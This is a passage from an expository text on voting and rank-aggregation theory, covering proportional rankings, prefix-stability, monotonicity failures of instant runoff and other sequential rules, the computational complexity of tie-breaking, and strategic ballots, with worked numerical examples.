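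Haris Aziz and co-authors, in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024), repair this with *reverse sequential rules*. These use any proportional method for filling several seats to choose m−1 of the m candidates, put the one left out in last place, and repeat with the rest. On the nine ballots, any proportional choice of three candidates includes both a and b, so c or d comes last. Every initial segment of the resulting ranking is proportional in Dummett's sense. According to Lederer, reverse sequential rules satisfy all the axioms in the instant runoff theorem except quasi-reinforcement, so they gain stronger proportionality but lose a guarantee about how the ranking behaves when electorates merge.

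Another approach counts pairs of candidates. The output should agree with a group that has 40% of the votes on at least 40% of the pairs, rounded down. Aziz, Lederer and Sharara, in *Proportional Rank Aggregation with Generalized Kemeny Utilities*, illustrate this with six candidates, where 60% of the voters rank a>b>c>d>e>f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The output should therefore agree with the majority on at least 9 of the 15 pairs and with the minority on at least 6. Kemeny's rule returns the majority's ranking, which agrees with the minority on none. Instant runoff puts a first and f second, then orders b, c, d and e arbitrarily, because no voter ranks any of them first. Depending on how these ties are broken, the result agrees with the majority on 5 to 11 pairs and with the minority on the remaining 10 to 4, so only some ways of breaking them give both groups their share.

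A drawback of counting all pairs equally is that the ranking a>b>f>e>d>c gives the groups exactly 9 and 6 pairs, even though the minority decides only the lower places. Aziz and colleagues therefore also weight each pair by the place of its higher candidate in the output, for instance with weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The minority is then due 51 of 129 points, but a>b>f>e>d>c gives it only 17. Instant runoff gives it at most 49, even if every tie breaks in its favour.

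Research on proportional rankings is recent. Lederer's *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) traces it to a 2024 paper on the squared Kemeny rule, which adds up the squares of the ballots' swap distances. One of Lederer's proposals is similar to sequential Borda. It repeatedly places the Borda winner next, but reweights the ballots along the way to keep the outcome proportional.

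### Top places that don't depend on the lower ones

Lederer's theorem on sequential plurality instead uses a condition called *prefix-stability*. Suppose a rule returns a ranking that starts with a>b, and voters then reorder only the candidates they rank below both a and b. A voter with the ballot b>c>a>d>e, for example, may swap d and e but must leave c where it is. Prefix-stability requires that the rule still return some ranking that starts with a>b, and likewise for initial segments of any other length.

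Borda scores violate this. If 3 voters rank a>c>b and 2 rank b>c>a, the scores are 6 for a, 5 for c and 4 for b. If the three voters then swap b and c, both of which they rank below a, we get the earlier five-voter profile, in which one-shot and sequential Borda put b first.

Sequential plurality can't behave like this, because its counts stay the same until it has placed the whole initial segment. Up to that point, each ballot still contains a member of the segment, so the ballot's top remaining candidate is in the part that hasn't changed.

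Instant runoff is also prefix-stable. In fact, voters can reorder everything they rank below the winner without changing any place in the result, because the winner stays on all the ballots to the end and so no ballot ever counts for a candidate ranked below the winner. Unlike sequential plurality, instant runoff lacks both independence at the top and *faithfulness*, which requires that an electorate of one voter get exactly that voter's ranking. It fails faithfulness because candidates without first places tie.

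Sequential plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, continuity, quasi-reinforcement, independence at the top, faithfulness and prefix-stability. The proof first shows that if two electorates each have an output with x on top, so does the merged electorate. Young's 1975 argument about scoring rules then implies that some scoring vector decides who can come first. Prefix-stability rules out every vector except plurality, because if lower places differed in value, reordering the candidates below the winner could lift a rival past it, as in the Borda example. Independence at the top extends the result from first place to the whole ranking. Lederer notes that the proof needs prefix-stability only for the first place.

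The condition's appeal depends on how much the lower places on a ballot should count. A committee member's ranking of applicants they hardly looked at shouldn't decide who gets the job. But ignoring lower places also lets sequential plurality put the Condorcet loser first in the 12-voter profile.

### How far one swap can move Kemeny's ranking

Kemeny's rule uses every pair on every ballot, and a small change near the bottom of one ballot can produce a very different ranking. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in the full version of *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, prove that there is a profile with exactly two Kemeny rankings, a>b>c>d>e>f and e>c>f>a>d>b, which order 10 of the 15 pairs differently. Suppose the tie-break selects the alphabetical one. If a voter with the ballot f>e>d>b>c>a swaps b and c, in fourth and fifth place, only e>c>f>a>d>b remains optimal, so e moves from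 fifth to first and f from last to third. The effect grows with the number of candidates m, because in the general construction the two rankings disagree on all but m−1 pairs, which is 36 out of 45 for ten candidates.

Undoing the swap breaks prefix-stability, but making it doesn't, because the original winner, a, is last on that ballot and nothing lies below it. After the swap, e is the winner and the voter ranks it second, so exchanging c and b again changes only the order below the winner, yet it lets the tie-break put a first. If all tied rankings count as outputs, e>c>f>a>d>b is still among them after one such exchange, but two voters making the same exchange can be enough to remove it.

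The example comes from a study of dishonest voting. A voter who truly thinks f>e>d>b>c>a agrees with the alphabetical ranking on only one pair, but casting the false ballot produces a ranking that agrees with the voter on nine. Eberl and Lederer prove that, with at least five candidates and an even number of voters, every anonymous rule that respects unanimous preferences, including Kemeny's, sometimes rewards a voter for lying. One-shot scoring rules are worse in one respect, because a voter who disagrees with their output on every pair can sometimes improve it by lying, which is impossible under Kemeny's rule.

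The sequential rules are also not stable in general. In the seven-voter example where b and c tied for elimination, one voter changing their first choice can move b from first place to last under instant runoff. Prefix-stability limits only the effect of changes low on the ballots, not changes at the top.

### The reversed theorems

Reversing the ballots turns Lederer's two theorems into characterizations of sequential veto and Coombs' rule. All the rules in the table are also anonymous, neutral and continuous, and in each row no other rule satisfies these three conditions together with the ones listed. The row for Kemeny's rule gives Lederer's 2024 version of Young's theorem.

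| Rule | Merging electorates | Deleting a candidate | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Reinforcement | Independence at the top and bottom | Faithfulness |
| Instant runoff | Quasi-reinforcement | Independence at the bottom | Minority protection |
| Coombs' rule | Quasi-reinforcement | Independence at the bottom | Faithfulness, suffix-stability |
| Sequential plurality | Quasi-reinforcement | Independence at the top | Faithfulness, prefix-stability |
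| Sequential veto | Quasi-reinforcement | Independence at the top | Minority rejection |

*Suffix-stability* protects the lowest places in a ranking. If Coombs' rule puts d last and c just above it, and voters then reorder only the candidates they rank above both c and d, at least one output ranking will still end in c>d. This suits a committee that has to agree on which entries to drop and whose members have thought hard only about the weakest ones.

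*Minority rejection* says that a candidate whom more than 1/m of the voters put last must not come first. This demand is much more drastic than its mirror image. Take 3 voters with c>b>a and 2 with a>b>c. A majority puts c first, but two fifths put it last, so c can't win, and sequential veto returns b>c>a. With ten candidates, slightly more than a tenth of the voters can block anyone, even a candidate whom all the other voters put first. A small board that needs a chair whom nobody strongly opposes might accept that, but it would be hard to defend in a public election.

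## When gaining support lowers a candidate's place

Moving up on some ballots never lowers a candidate's place under a one-shot scoring rule, but it can under every sequential rule. Removing winners guarantees only that a first-place candidate who gains support stays first, while removing losers guarantees only that gaining support never drops a candidate to last place.

### What monotonicity requires

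A rule for electing one winner is monotonic if the winner still wins after some voters move it up their ballots without changing the order of the other candidates. Sanver and Zwicker (2006), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, call this simple monotonicity and note that most voting rules in the literature satisfy it. A rule that outputs a full ranking is monotonic if, whenever it ranks x above y and some voters then raise x in the same way, x stays above y. A candidate that gains support then cannot drop, because no candidate below can overtake it.

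One-shot scoring rules satisfy both versions. When a ballot raises x, x earns at least as many points from it as before. Each candidate that x passes drops one place and earns at most as many points as before, and the others stay where they were. So x's total can't fall and no rival's total can rise. This holds whenever a higher place is never worth less than a lower one, and Smith showed that a point system without this property is not monotonic.

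Under Kemeny's rule, a candidate in first place also can't lose it by gaining support. If x tops the Kemeny ranking and a voter moves x past one rival, that ranking comes one swap closer to the ballots. No other ranking can come closer by more than one swap, so x stays on top. By the same reasoning, a candidate in last place stays there when a voter lowers it.

### A winner that loses by gaining votes

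Take 17 voters and count by instant runoff:

- 6 voters: a>b>c
- 5 voters: c>a>b
- 4 voters: b>c>a
- 2 voters: b>a>c

Candidates a and b have 6 first places each and c has 5, so c is eliminated. Its five ballots pass to a, which beats b by 11 to 6, and the ranking is a>b>c. If the last two voters change their votes to a>b>c, a has 8 first places, c has 5 and b has 4. Now b is eliminated, its four ballots pass to c, and c beats a by 9 to 8. The ranking becomes c>a>b, so gaining two first places has moved a from first to second, and the two voters who changed their votes get c, which they rank last, as the winner.

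*Closeness Matters* (Miller 2012) gives the exact conditions for three candidates and a large electorate. Let x be the winner, y the other finalist and z the candidate eliminated first. Extra support can defeat x if and only if z has more than a quarter of the first places and beats x head to head. To lose, x must take enough first places from y to push y below z, but must stay short of a majority, or it would win at once. Then y and z share more than half of the first places and z has more than y, so z has more than a quarter. In the example, c has 5 of 17 first places and beats a by 9 to 8.

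If the candidates lie on a line and nobody ranks the middle one last, extra support can lower a candidate's place only when the middle candidate is eliminated first with more than a quarter of the first places. In that case, instant runoff also eliminates a Condorcet winner. The problem can also arise with clones, because when a majority splits its first places between two of them, extra support for the stronger one can make the other win.

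### Smith's theorem

Smith proved in 1973 that elimination fails in this way for every scoring vector. His proof, which *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems* reproduces, needs only one profile of 37 voters:

- 10 voters: a>b>c
- 9 voters: b>c>a
- 8 voters: c>a>b
- 4 voters: a>c>b
- 3 voters: b>a>c
- 3 voters: c>b>a

As before, the three places score 1, t and 0, where t ranges from 0 (plurality) to 1 (veto). The scores are 14+11t for a, 12+13t for b and 11+13t for c. Candidate c has the lowest score for every t, so it is eliminated, and a then beats b by 22 to 15.

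Suppose the last six voters now move a above b, so that three of them vote a>b>c and three vote c>a>b. Nobody has moved c, so its score is still 11+13t. But b's score has dropped to 9+13t, so b is eliminated instead, and c beats a by 20 to 17.

The proof uses two kinds of ballot so that b's total loss does not depend on t. Moving a from second place to first lowers b's score by 1−t points, and moving a from last place to second lowers it by t points. One change of each kind therefore lowers b's score by one point under every vector. After three of each, b goes from one point ahead of c to two points behind.

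If the six voters change their ballots one at a time, a wins before the first change and loses after the last. So at some step, a single voter stops a from being the sole winner by raising it. The example extends to any number of additional candidates, because those placed at the bottom of every ballot are eliminated before a, b or c.

Unlike one-shot scoring, an elimination rule compares a's rivals with each other before comparing them with a. Taking support from b does not hurt a against b, but it helps c against b, and c is the rival that can beat a.

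### Removing winners protects only first place

A sequential-winner rule fills first place by one-shot scoring, so a winner that gains support stays on top. Lower places have no such protection. Count these 16 ballots by sequential plurality:

- 7 voters: x>y>z
- 6 voters: z>x>y
- 3 voters: y>x>z

At first x has the most first places and comes first. Without x, y beats z by 10 to 6, so the result is x>y>z. Then two of the x>y>z voters move y to the top of their rankings. Now x and y have 5 first places each and z has 6, so z comes first. Without z, x beats y by 11 to 5, so the result is z>x>y. Candidate y has gained two first places but dropped from second to third.

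Candidate y had come second because x, which beats it head to head in both profiles, won the first round and was removed. When y took votes from x, z won the first round instead, and x stayed in the race for second place. Gaining support can lower y's place only by changing who wins an earlier round. If each earlier round has the same winner as before, the later recounts differ only by y's gains, which can't hurt y.

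Reversing the ballots gives a corresponding example for elimination. Suppose 5 voters rank z>y>x, 6 rank y>x>z and 5 rank z>x>y. Coombs' rule removes z, which has 6 last places, and then y beats x by 11 to 5, so y wins. If two of the z>x>y voters raise y to second place, x has 7 last places and is removed instead. Then z beats y by 10 to 6, and y finishes second.

Under an elimination rule, a candidate that isn't the lowest scorer can't fall to last place by gaining support, because its own score doesn't fall and no other score rises. With three candidates, elimination can therefore demote a raised candidate only from first to second, and a sequential-winner rule only from second to third. By reversal, Smith's theorem shows that every sequential-winner rule has profiles where a raised candidate drops from second to third. An employer filling one post has more reason to worry about the drop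 from first to second, while a committee that must drop one proposal has more reason to worry about the drop from second to third.

### What repeated choice can and can't guarantee

Bouyssou studied this problem for ranking by choosing, which repeatedly chooses a top class using the results of pairwise contests. Sequential Borda works this way except in how it handles ties, because Borda scores are sums of head-to-head margins.

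One of his examples can be read as a league of seven teams, a to g. In each round, the teams with the most wins against the other remaining teams take the next place and are removed. At the start, d has 5 wins and b and c have 4 each, and the final ranking is d>c>e, then a and g level, then b, then f. b ranks so low because it beat c, d, e and f, and three of those wins stop counting once c, d and e are removed. If a had beaten d instead of losing, d would have 4 wins and tie with b and c for the most. The ranking would then be b, c and d level, then e, then a, f and g level. The extra win would move a from above b to below it.

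Bouyssou proved that a choice method avoids such reversals if its choice depends only on contests among the remaining candidates, a chosen candidate that gains support stays chosen, and deleting unchosen candidates never changes the choice. Suppose x gains support but is chosen neither before nor after the gain. By the third condition, deleting x changes neither choice, and without x the contests are the same before and after. So the top class is the same in both cases, and the argument repeats on the remaining candidates until x is chosen.

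Ranking by score fails the third condition. In the 12-voter profile, c loses under plurality, but deleting it changes the plurality winner from a to b. Some methods based on who beats whom do satisfy the condition, but they produce many ties. For example, a three-way majority cycle leaves all three candidates tied.

Even these methods allow a beaten rival to catch up with the raised candidate, though not to pass it. Bouyssou also showed that no method in a broad class of fairly selective ones can prevent this. Among seven well-known ways of choosing from a table of wins and losses, only the *top cycle*, the smallest group whose members beat everyone outside it, gives a ranking that is monotonic in the full sense. However, it separates candidates poorly, since it ties them all whenever a majority cycle runs through all of them.

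Durand (2001), in *A note on monotonicity in iterated choice functions*, proved a related conjecture of Bouyssou's about strict monotonicity, which requires any gain in support to break a tie. Repeating a strictly monotonic choice that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike never gives a strictly monotonic ranking. A two-voter example shows this for Borda scores. If the voters rank c>a>b and c>b>a, sequential Borda puts c first and leaves a and b tied. If the second voter moves b to the top, the result is the same, because b gained only over c, which the rule then removes. One-shot Borda would put b ahead of a. As Bouyssou remarks, strict monotonicity is a demanding condition, and one-shot plurality doesn't meet it either.

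The trade-off lies in his first condition. Choosing repeatedly by the scores in the original profile is monotonic, but it amounts to one-shot scoring and gives up independence at the top. In *On ranking by first and last choosing*, Bisdorff (2021) works from both ends at once and accepts a partial ranking.

### Cutting at the average

Some elimination methods fail less than others. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda’s elimination and Nanson’s rules*, point out that Baldwin's rule and Nanson's method can fail only when there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner that gains support is still one. With a majority cycle, Baldwin's rule does fail:

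- 3 voters: a>b>c
- 2 voters: b>c>a
- 4 voters: c>a>b
- 2 voters: b>a>c

The Borda scores are 12 for a, 11 for b and 10 for c. Baldwin's rule removes c, and a beats b by 7 to 4. If the last two voters move a to the top, the scores become 14, 9 and 10. Baldwin's rule then removes b, and c beats a by 6 to 5.

Nanson's method elects a both times, because neither b nor c scores above the average of 11, so both are removed together. Felsenthal and Nurmi prove that with three candidates, a Nanson winner never loses by gaining support. When the winner x gains support, the average stays the same and no rival's score rises, so a rival that was removed before is removed again. Baldwin's rule has no fixed threshold, so a rival can survive because another rival's score has fallen below its own. With four or more candidates, a Nanson winner can also lose by gaining support, and neither rule is safer in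 every case.

The average can also be the cut-off for other scoring vectors. According to *Comparing Two Ways for Eliminating Candidates in Three-Alternative Elections*, using it makes three-candidate elections less prone to the failure but also less likely to elect a Condorcet winner.

### How much it matters

Felsenthal and Nurmi regard monotonicity failure as "the most serious pathology" a voting procedure can have, and suggest that procedures that allow it should perhaps be rejected outright. Keskin and colleagues explain that if winning people over can make a candidate lose the election, the candidate can't be sure that campaigning for their support is worthwhile.

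The main defence of instant runoff comes from FairVote, an American group that campaigns for it. Its *Monotonicity and IRV* argues that a loses because b's loss of votes changes a's opponent in the final round, not because a gained votes. The 17-voter example supports this, since b would also have gone out first and c would have won if the two b>a>c voters had stayed at home. New voters who put a first can never hurt a under instant runoff.

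That is correct about the mechanism, but it is little help to a candidate who campaigns among a rival's supporters, since those votes have to come from the rival. Changes in turnout can also still do harm. Suppose 1 voter ranks a>b>c, 3 rank a>c>b, 3 rank b>a>c and 2 rank c>b>a. Candidate c goes out and b beats a by 5 to 4. If two more c>b>a voters turn up, b goes out instead, and a, whom the new voters rank last, beats c by 7 to 4.

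Voters can also exploit this failure tactically. In an example of Miller's, 38 voters rank b>c>a, 32 rank a>b>c and 30 rank c>a>b. Candidate c goes out and a wins. If three of b's supporters put c first and b second, a goes out and b wins by 67 to 33. FairVote calls such tactics far-fetched because they need good information about other people's ballots and can backfire. Both points apply here, since if seven supporters tried it, b would go out and c would win. Such tactics are more likely in small committees, whose members often know each other's views, than in public elections.

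FairVote gives more weight to *later-no-harm* than to monotonicity. Later-no-harm is the guarantee that ranking a second choice can't hurt a voter's first choice. Instant runoff meets it because it counts a voter's second choice only after the first has been eliminated, but Borda does not meet it. Borda rules without elimination avoid monotonicity failures, but Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, found that these rules give voters more occasions than instant runoff to gain by leaving candidates off their ballots or by promoting a compromise candidate.

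Miller adds that the failure usually goes unnoticed, because detecting it means comparing the actual ballots with ballots that nobody cast. It also requires a close race between three candidates, which makes it rare in elections overall. But a recount that moves a few first places from another candidate to the winner could reveal it, and officials would then have to announce that the original winner had lost because of the extra votes. A hiring committee that publishes its ballots faces the same risk, since a rejected applicant could work out that a less favourable ranking from one referee would have got them the job.

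## How hard it is to list every possible outcome

With a fixed tie-break, all nine rules produce one ranking quickly. Finding which places a candidate could reach if ties were broken differently is also quick for the one-shot rules, but it is NP-hard for the six sequential rules.

### One ranking or all of them

With n voters and m candidates, one count takes about nm steps. A one-shot rule needs one count and a sequential rule needs about m counts, so a sequential rule with a thousand voters and a hundred candidates takes about ten million steps, which is trivial for a computer. The rounds have to run one after another, though. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) cites a 2017 proof that instant runoff with a fixed tie-break is P-complete, so using many processors probably can't make it drastically faster.

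Under a one-shot rule, if h candidates score higher than x and t others share x's score, x can take any place from h+1 to h+t+1, and no other.

For sequential rules, researchers call the full list of outcomes *parallel-universes tie-breaking*, because each way of breaking each tie is followed as if in its own universe. Boehmer and colleagues turn it into the yes-or-no question of whether, given the ballots, a candidate d and a place k, the rule selects some ranking with d in place k.

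A "yes" answer is easy to check, since anyone given a suitable order of removal can redo the count. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked easily in this way form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

### A logic problem inside an instant runoff

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia stated without proof in 2009 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a candidate can win under instant runoff. Other researchers cited the result for years. Boehmer and colleagues knew of no published proof and gave one that turns a hard problem in logic into an election.

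The logic problem is satisfiability. It asks whether one can make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds. A clause here names up to three literals, meaning variables or their negations, and holds if at least one of them is true. Take three variables and four clauses:

- x or y or z
- x or not-y or not-z
- not-x or y or not-z
- not-x or not-y or z

Every literal occurs in exactly two clauses, as the proof requires. Setting all three variables to true satisfies every clause, but setting x and y to true and z to false makes the last clause false.

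The election has one candidate for each clause, one for each literal, and two more called d and w. Only the top of each ballot matters:

- 100 voters: d
- 99 voters: w>d
- 98 voters for each clause: clause>w>d
- 60 voters for each literal: literal>its negation>w>d
- 2 voters for each literal and each clause containing it: literal>clause>w>d

For the four clauses above this comes to 12 candidates and 975 voters.

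Each literal starts with 60+2+2 = 64 first places, fewer than any other candidate, so all six literals tie for elimination. If x is removed, 60 of its ballots pass to not-x, which then has 124 first places and is safe for a while. Two ballots pass to each clause that contains x. The four literals of the other two variables still have 64 first places, now the fewest, so the next round removes one of them. After three rounds, the rule has removed exactly one literal of each variable. The removed literals represent the true ones.

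At this point d has 100 first places and w has 99. Each clause's candidate has 98, plus 2 for each true literal in the clause, so it has at least 100 if the clause is true and 98 if it isn't.

If every clause holds, w has the fewest ballots and leaves. Its ballots go to d, as do those of the clauses and the remaining literals when they leave, so d wins. If some clause fails, a clause with 98 ballots leaves instead, and its ballots lift w to 197. Only d's 100 voters prefer d to w, so d can't gain any ballots while w remains, and d leaves before w.

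In the example, removing x, y and z elects d. Removing x, y and not-z leaves the last clause with 98. That clause is eliminated, then d is eliminated in the next round and finishes eighth of twelve.

So d can win if and only if all the clauses can be true at once. With 30 variables and 40 clauses, the same construction gives 102 candidates and about 8,000 voters, and breaking the ties in different ways can remove more than a billion different sets of literals.

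Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh proved in 2014 that the same question is NP-hard for Coombs' rule and Baldwin's rule. Boehmer and colleagues gave another proof for Coombs' rule, based on finding a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. With their ballots, d can survive the early rounds only if the rule keeps removing points linked to every point already removed.

### Tracking sets instead of orders

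The rest of a count depends on which candidates have left, and not on the order in which they left. Boehmer and colleagues use this to search much faster than by trying every order:

1. Mark the empty set as reachable.
2. For each reachable set, recount the ballots without its members. For each candidate that the rule could remove next, mark the set with that candidate added.
3. Under a sequential-winner rule, d can take place k if and only if some reachable set of k−1 other candidates leaves d with the highest score, possibly tied. Under a sequential-loser rule, the set must have m−k members and d must have the lowest score.

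In the earlier seven-voter example, b and c tied for elimination under instant runoff, so {b} and {c} are both reachable. Candidate a then loses to whichever of the two remains, so {a, b} and {a, c} are reachable but {b, c} isn't. Either b or c can win, but a can't.

The running time is of order 2^m × nm², because m candidates have 2^m subsets. Twenty candidates have about a million subsets but more than two quintillion possible orders. The method works for every scoring vector, and a much faster one probably doesn't exist for instant runoff, Coombs' rule or Baldwin's rule. Boehmer and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than m would refute the *exponential time hypothesis*, a widely held conjecture that the time needed for satisfiability with three literals per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables.

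It takes much less computation to find who can finish at the end of the ranking that a rule fills first. To learn who can finish in the top three of a hundred candidates under a sequential-winner rule, one needs to check only the 5,051 possible sets of at most two removed candidates. The same is true of the bottom three places under a sequential-loser rule, but first place depends on all its rounds.

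### When only a few people vote

Hiring committees often have more applicants than members, so it matters whether a small number of voters makes the problem easier. The theory of parameterized complexity distinguishes several cases:

- A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in the number of voters n if the running time is some function of n, however steep, times a fixed power of the size of the input.
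- It is in *XP* if the running time is a power of the input size for each fixed n, but the power may grow with n.
- It is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter method for it would give one for a large class of problems that have resisted all attempts. This is strong evidence that no such method exists.

The two kinds of running time differ greatly. With 5 voters (n) and 100 candidates (m), 2^n × m² is 320,000 and m^n is ten billion.

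Instant runoff is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, n. At most n candidates have any first places at the start. The others are eliminated first, and removing them changes no ballot's first choice. This leaves at most 2^n subsets of candidates to examine, so a committee of five has at most 32, however many people applied.

For Coombs' rule, the problem is W[1]-hard but in XP when the parameter is the number of voters, n. The XP method searches over lists of each voter's current last choice instead of sets of removed candidates. Each list determines who has been removed. Everyone below a voter's current last choice must have been removed, and every removed candidate is below the current last choice on at least one original ballot, because the rule only removes a candidate who is last on some ballot. For example, suppose one voter ranks a>b>c>d, another ranks c>a>d>b, and both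 currently have b last. Then c and d have been removed, because they are below b on the first ballot, and a has not, because it is above b on both. With m candidates, there are at most m^n such lists.

The hardness proof for Coombs' rule starts from the problem of choosing one point from each of ℓ groups in a network so that no two chosen points are linked. Boehmer and colleagues encode this problem with only 2ℓ+9 voters, however large the groups are. This can work because each removal under Coombs' rule uncovers a new last choice on every ballot that had the removed candidate last, so a few long ballots can hold a lot of information. Instant runoff, by contrast, removes most of the candidates on such ballots at the start.

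Deciding whether a candidate can win under Baldwin's rule is NP-complete even with eight voters. The rule can remove a candidate who is in the middle of every ballot, so knowing each voter's last choice among the remaining candidates is not enough to tell who has been removed. An XP algorithm parameterized by the number of voters would run in polynomial time for eight voters, so none exists unless P = NP.

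Borda scores depend only on head-to-head margins, and the proof uses pairs of ballots that create many margins at once. Suppose one voter ranks group A above B above C above D, and another ranks C above D above A above B, with the order inside every group reversed. The two ballots cancel out, except that every candidate in A beats every candidate in B by 2, and every candidate in C beats every candidate in D by 2. Four such pairs of ballots are enough to encode a network in which every point has three links, and the question is whether some t points touch every link.

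Each point and each link is a candidate, alongside d and some helpers. The margins force the rule to remove t or t−1 points first, and each removal lowers the centred score of the links at that point by 2. After the rule has removed a few helpers, d has −8, a link at a removed point has −8 or −10, and any other link has −6. If every link touches a removed point, the rule can remove all the links before d, then the helpers that beat d, and d can win. Otherwise, d eventually has the lowest score and the rule must remove it. Adding two opposite ballots changes no margin, so the result also holds for every larger even number of voters.

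### Plurality and veto change places

Under a sequential-winner rule, the one-shot count already settles who can come first. Boehmer and colleagues therefore ask whether a candidate can reach one of the top k places. This is NP-hard for all three scoring vectors, and the effect of having few voters mirrors the results for elimination:

| Rule | Question | Few voters | Few candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
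| Instant runoff | Can d win? | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Sequential veto | Can d reach the top k? | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Coombs' rule | Can d win? | W[1]-hard, in XP | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Sequential plurality | Can d reach the top k? | W[1]-hard, in XP | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Baldwin's rule | Can d win? | NP-complete for 8 voters | Fixed-parameter tractable |
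| Sequential Borda | Can d reach the top k? | NP-complete for 8 voters | Fixed-parameter tractable |

The reversal identity explains the pairs. Every algorithm carries over directly, because the algorithms handle all places in the ranking. The hardness results don't carry over as easily, because reversal turns the question of whether d can win under Coombs' rule into whether d can finish last under sequential plurality. Hardness for the top k places therefore needed separate proofs.

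Asking only about the top k places, with k small, doesn't make the problem fixed-parameter tractable for any of the three rules. Sequential plurality becomes tractable if the number of voters is also small, because in the first k rounds every voter's first choice must come from the top k places of their ballot. With five voters and k = 3, that leaves at most 15 candidates to consider. Sequential veto is tractable with few voters, however many places are asked about. For sequential Borda, it is an open question whether the problem is tractable when both k and the number of voters are small.

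### Checking a published result

Anyone can repeat the count if the organisation publishes its ballots and its tie-break, but a candidate may still claim that another tie-break would have given them a better result. An order of removal proves the claim if it is true. No short proof is known in general if it is false, so the organisation has to search the reachable sets of candidates. With ten candidates there are at most 1,024 of these sets. With eight voters, a hundred applicants and Baldwin's rule, a search may be infeasible in the worst case, although Borda scores tie less often than plurality scores.

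Kemeny's rule is harder to audit because its difficulty does not come from ties. Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026) recount in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* that even deciding who wins is complete for a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, tested how long the search takes in practice. Their program follows one way of breaking the ties to the end, backs up, tries the next, and remembers every set of candidates it has visited. It skips a branch if all the candidates left in it are already known winners. For instant runoff, it averaged 0.45 seconds on 10,000 random profiles with 30 voters and 30 candidates, chosen because their ties were hard to resolve. On 315 real profiles with complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, it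 averaged a third of a millisecond and never took longer than 0.06 seconds.

Other techniques did worse. An integer program, which states the question as a system of constraints for a general-purpose solver, took more than three and a half hours on average with 30 voters and 30 candidates. A neural network that predicted which branch to try first found half of the winners about 25% sooner, but made the whole search slower.

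Memory is the main limit, since the program ran out of it above 30 candidates. In a random profile with 30 voters and 30 candidates, only about 19 candidates have a first place on average, so dropping all the others at once leaves far fewer sets to store. Adding voters did not make the problem harder, because it makes ties rarer. Wang and colleagues expect their method to extend to Coombs' rule and Baldwin's rule with small changes.

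An organisation can avoid the search by drawing a tie-breaking order by lot before the count. The result is then unique and easy to check. Wang and colleagues, who found several possible instant runoff winners in 9.2% of the PrefLib profiles, object that an arbitrary or random device shouldn't decide a democratic election. Their objection is reasonable for a public office, but a full list of possible winners only shows that the ballots didn't settle the election, and somebody still has to choose among them.

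Some rules outside the three families avoid the difficulty, and others make it worse. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head majorities from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. Finding all its possible winners is NP-complete. River is a close relative of ranked pairs, but *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for finding all of River's possible winners. Roughly, Stable Voting elects a candidate who would win if some rival were absent, and it looks at the largest margins first. It must therefore explore many possible deletions, while a sequential rule makes one per round. Dickey and colleagues prove that, even if all the margins differ, finding its winner is complete for PSPACE, another class that contains NP and is probably larger.

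### Finding a false ballot that works

Suppose one voter knows all the other ballots and wants to make a particular candidate win. Under one-shot plurality, the voter puts that candidate first. Under veto, the voter puts the strongest rival last. Under Borda, the voter puts that candidate first and ranks the others from lowest current score to highest. If the method for a rule fails, no ballot works under that rule. The same methods work for the three sequential-winner rules because they rank the one-shot winner first.

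Elimination makes the task harder. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-hard for instant runoff. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia proved the same for Baldwin's rule in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011), and Davies, Narodytska and Walsh did so for Coombs' rule in *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012). In their construction, two candidates repeatedly tie for elimination, and the false ballot decides which one is eliminated. One ballot thus encodes a long series of yes-or-no choices, as the tie-breaks did in the election built from clauses.

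Davies and colleagues study two versions of Coombs' rule. One eliminates candidates until a single one is left, as in the definition used so far. The other stops as soon as a candidate has more than half of the first places. The two versions can elect different winners. In an earlier example, five of nine voters ranked c first, but elimination by last places removed c in the first round. With the majority stop, c wins at once. Finding a false ballot is NP-hard for both versions.

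Elkind and Lipmaa argued in 2005 that such hardness is a reason to use elimination rules, because they keep much of the original scoring rule while resisting manipulation. The protection is weak. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among elections with many candidates, and with five candidates a voter can try all 120 ballots. Davies and colleagues also cite experiments in which instant runoff was usually easy to manipulate. For larger elections there are rules of thumb, such as putting the favourite first and the others in reverse order of elimination. These can do much worse than the best plan. For Baldwin's rule, *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* describes elections with seven candidates and 42n votes in which one such method needs at least n more false ballots than necessary.

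A better argument for Baldwin's rule is that it less often gives voters a chance to gain by misreporting their preferences. Goto and Nakada cite a 2006 study by Favardin and Lepelley, which found that with three candidates Baldwin's and Nanson's rules are less open to manipulation than one-shot scoring rules. With so few candidates, the right ballot is easy to compute, so this advantage doesn't depend on voters failing to find it.

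When voters cast new ballots in each round, as members of the International Olympic Committee do when choosing host cities, a dishonest voter has more ways to manipulate the result. Davies and colleagues construct an election in which a single voter can get the desired winner only by changing their vote between rounds.

### How far each rule can stray from Kemeny's ranking

If Kemeny's ranking is too hard to compute, one-shot Borda gives a ranking whose total swap distance to the ballots is at most five times the smallest possible total, as Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved in 2006.

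The depth of a candidate x in a ranking is the number of candidates above x, and D is the average swap distance from the Kemeny ranking to the ballots.

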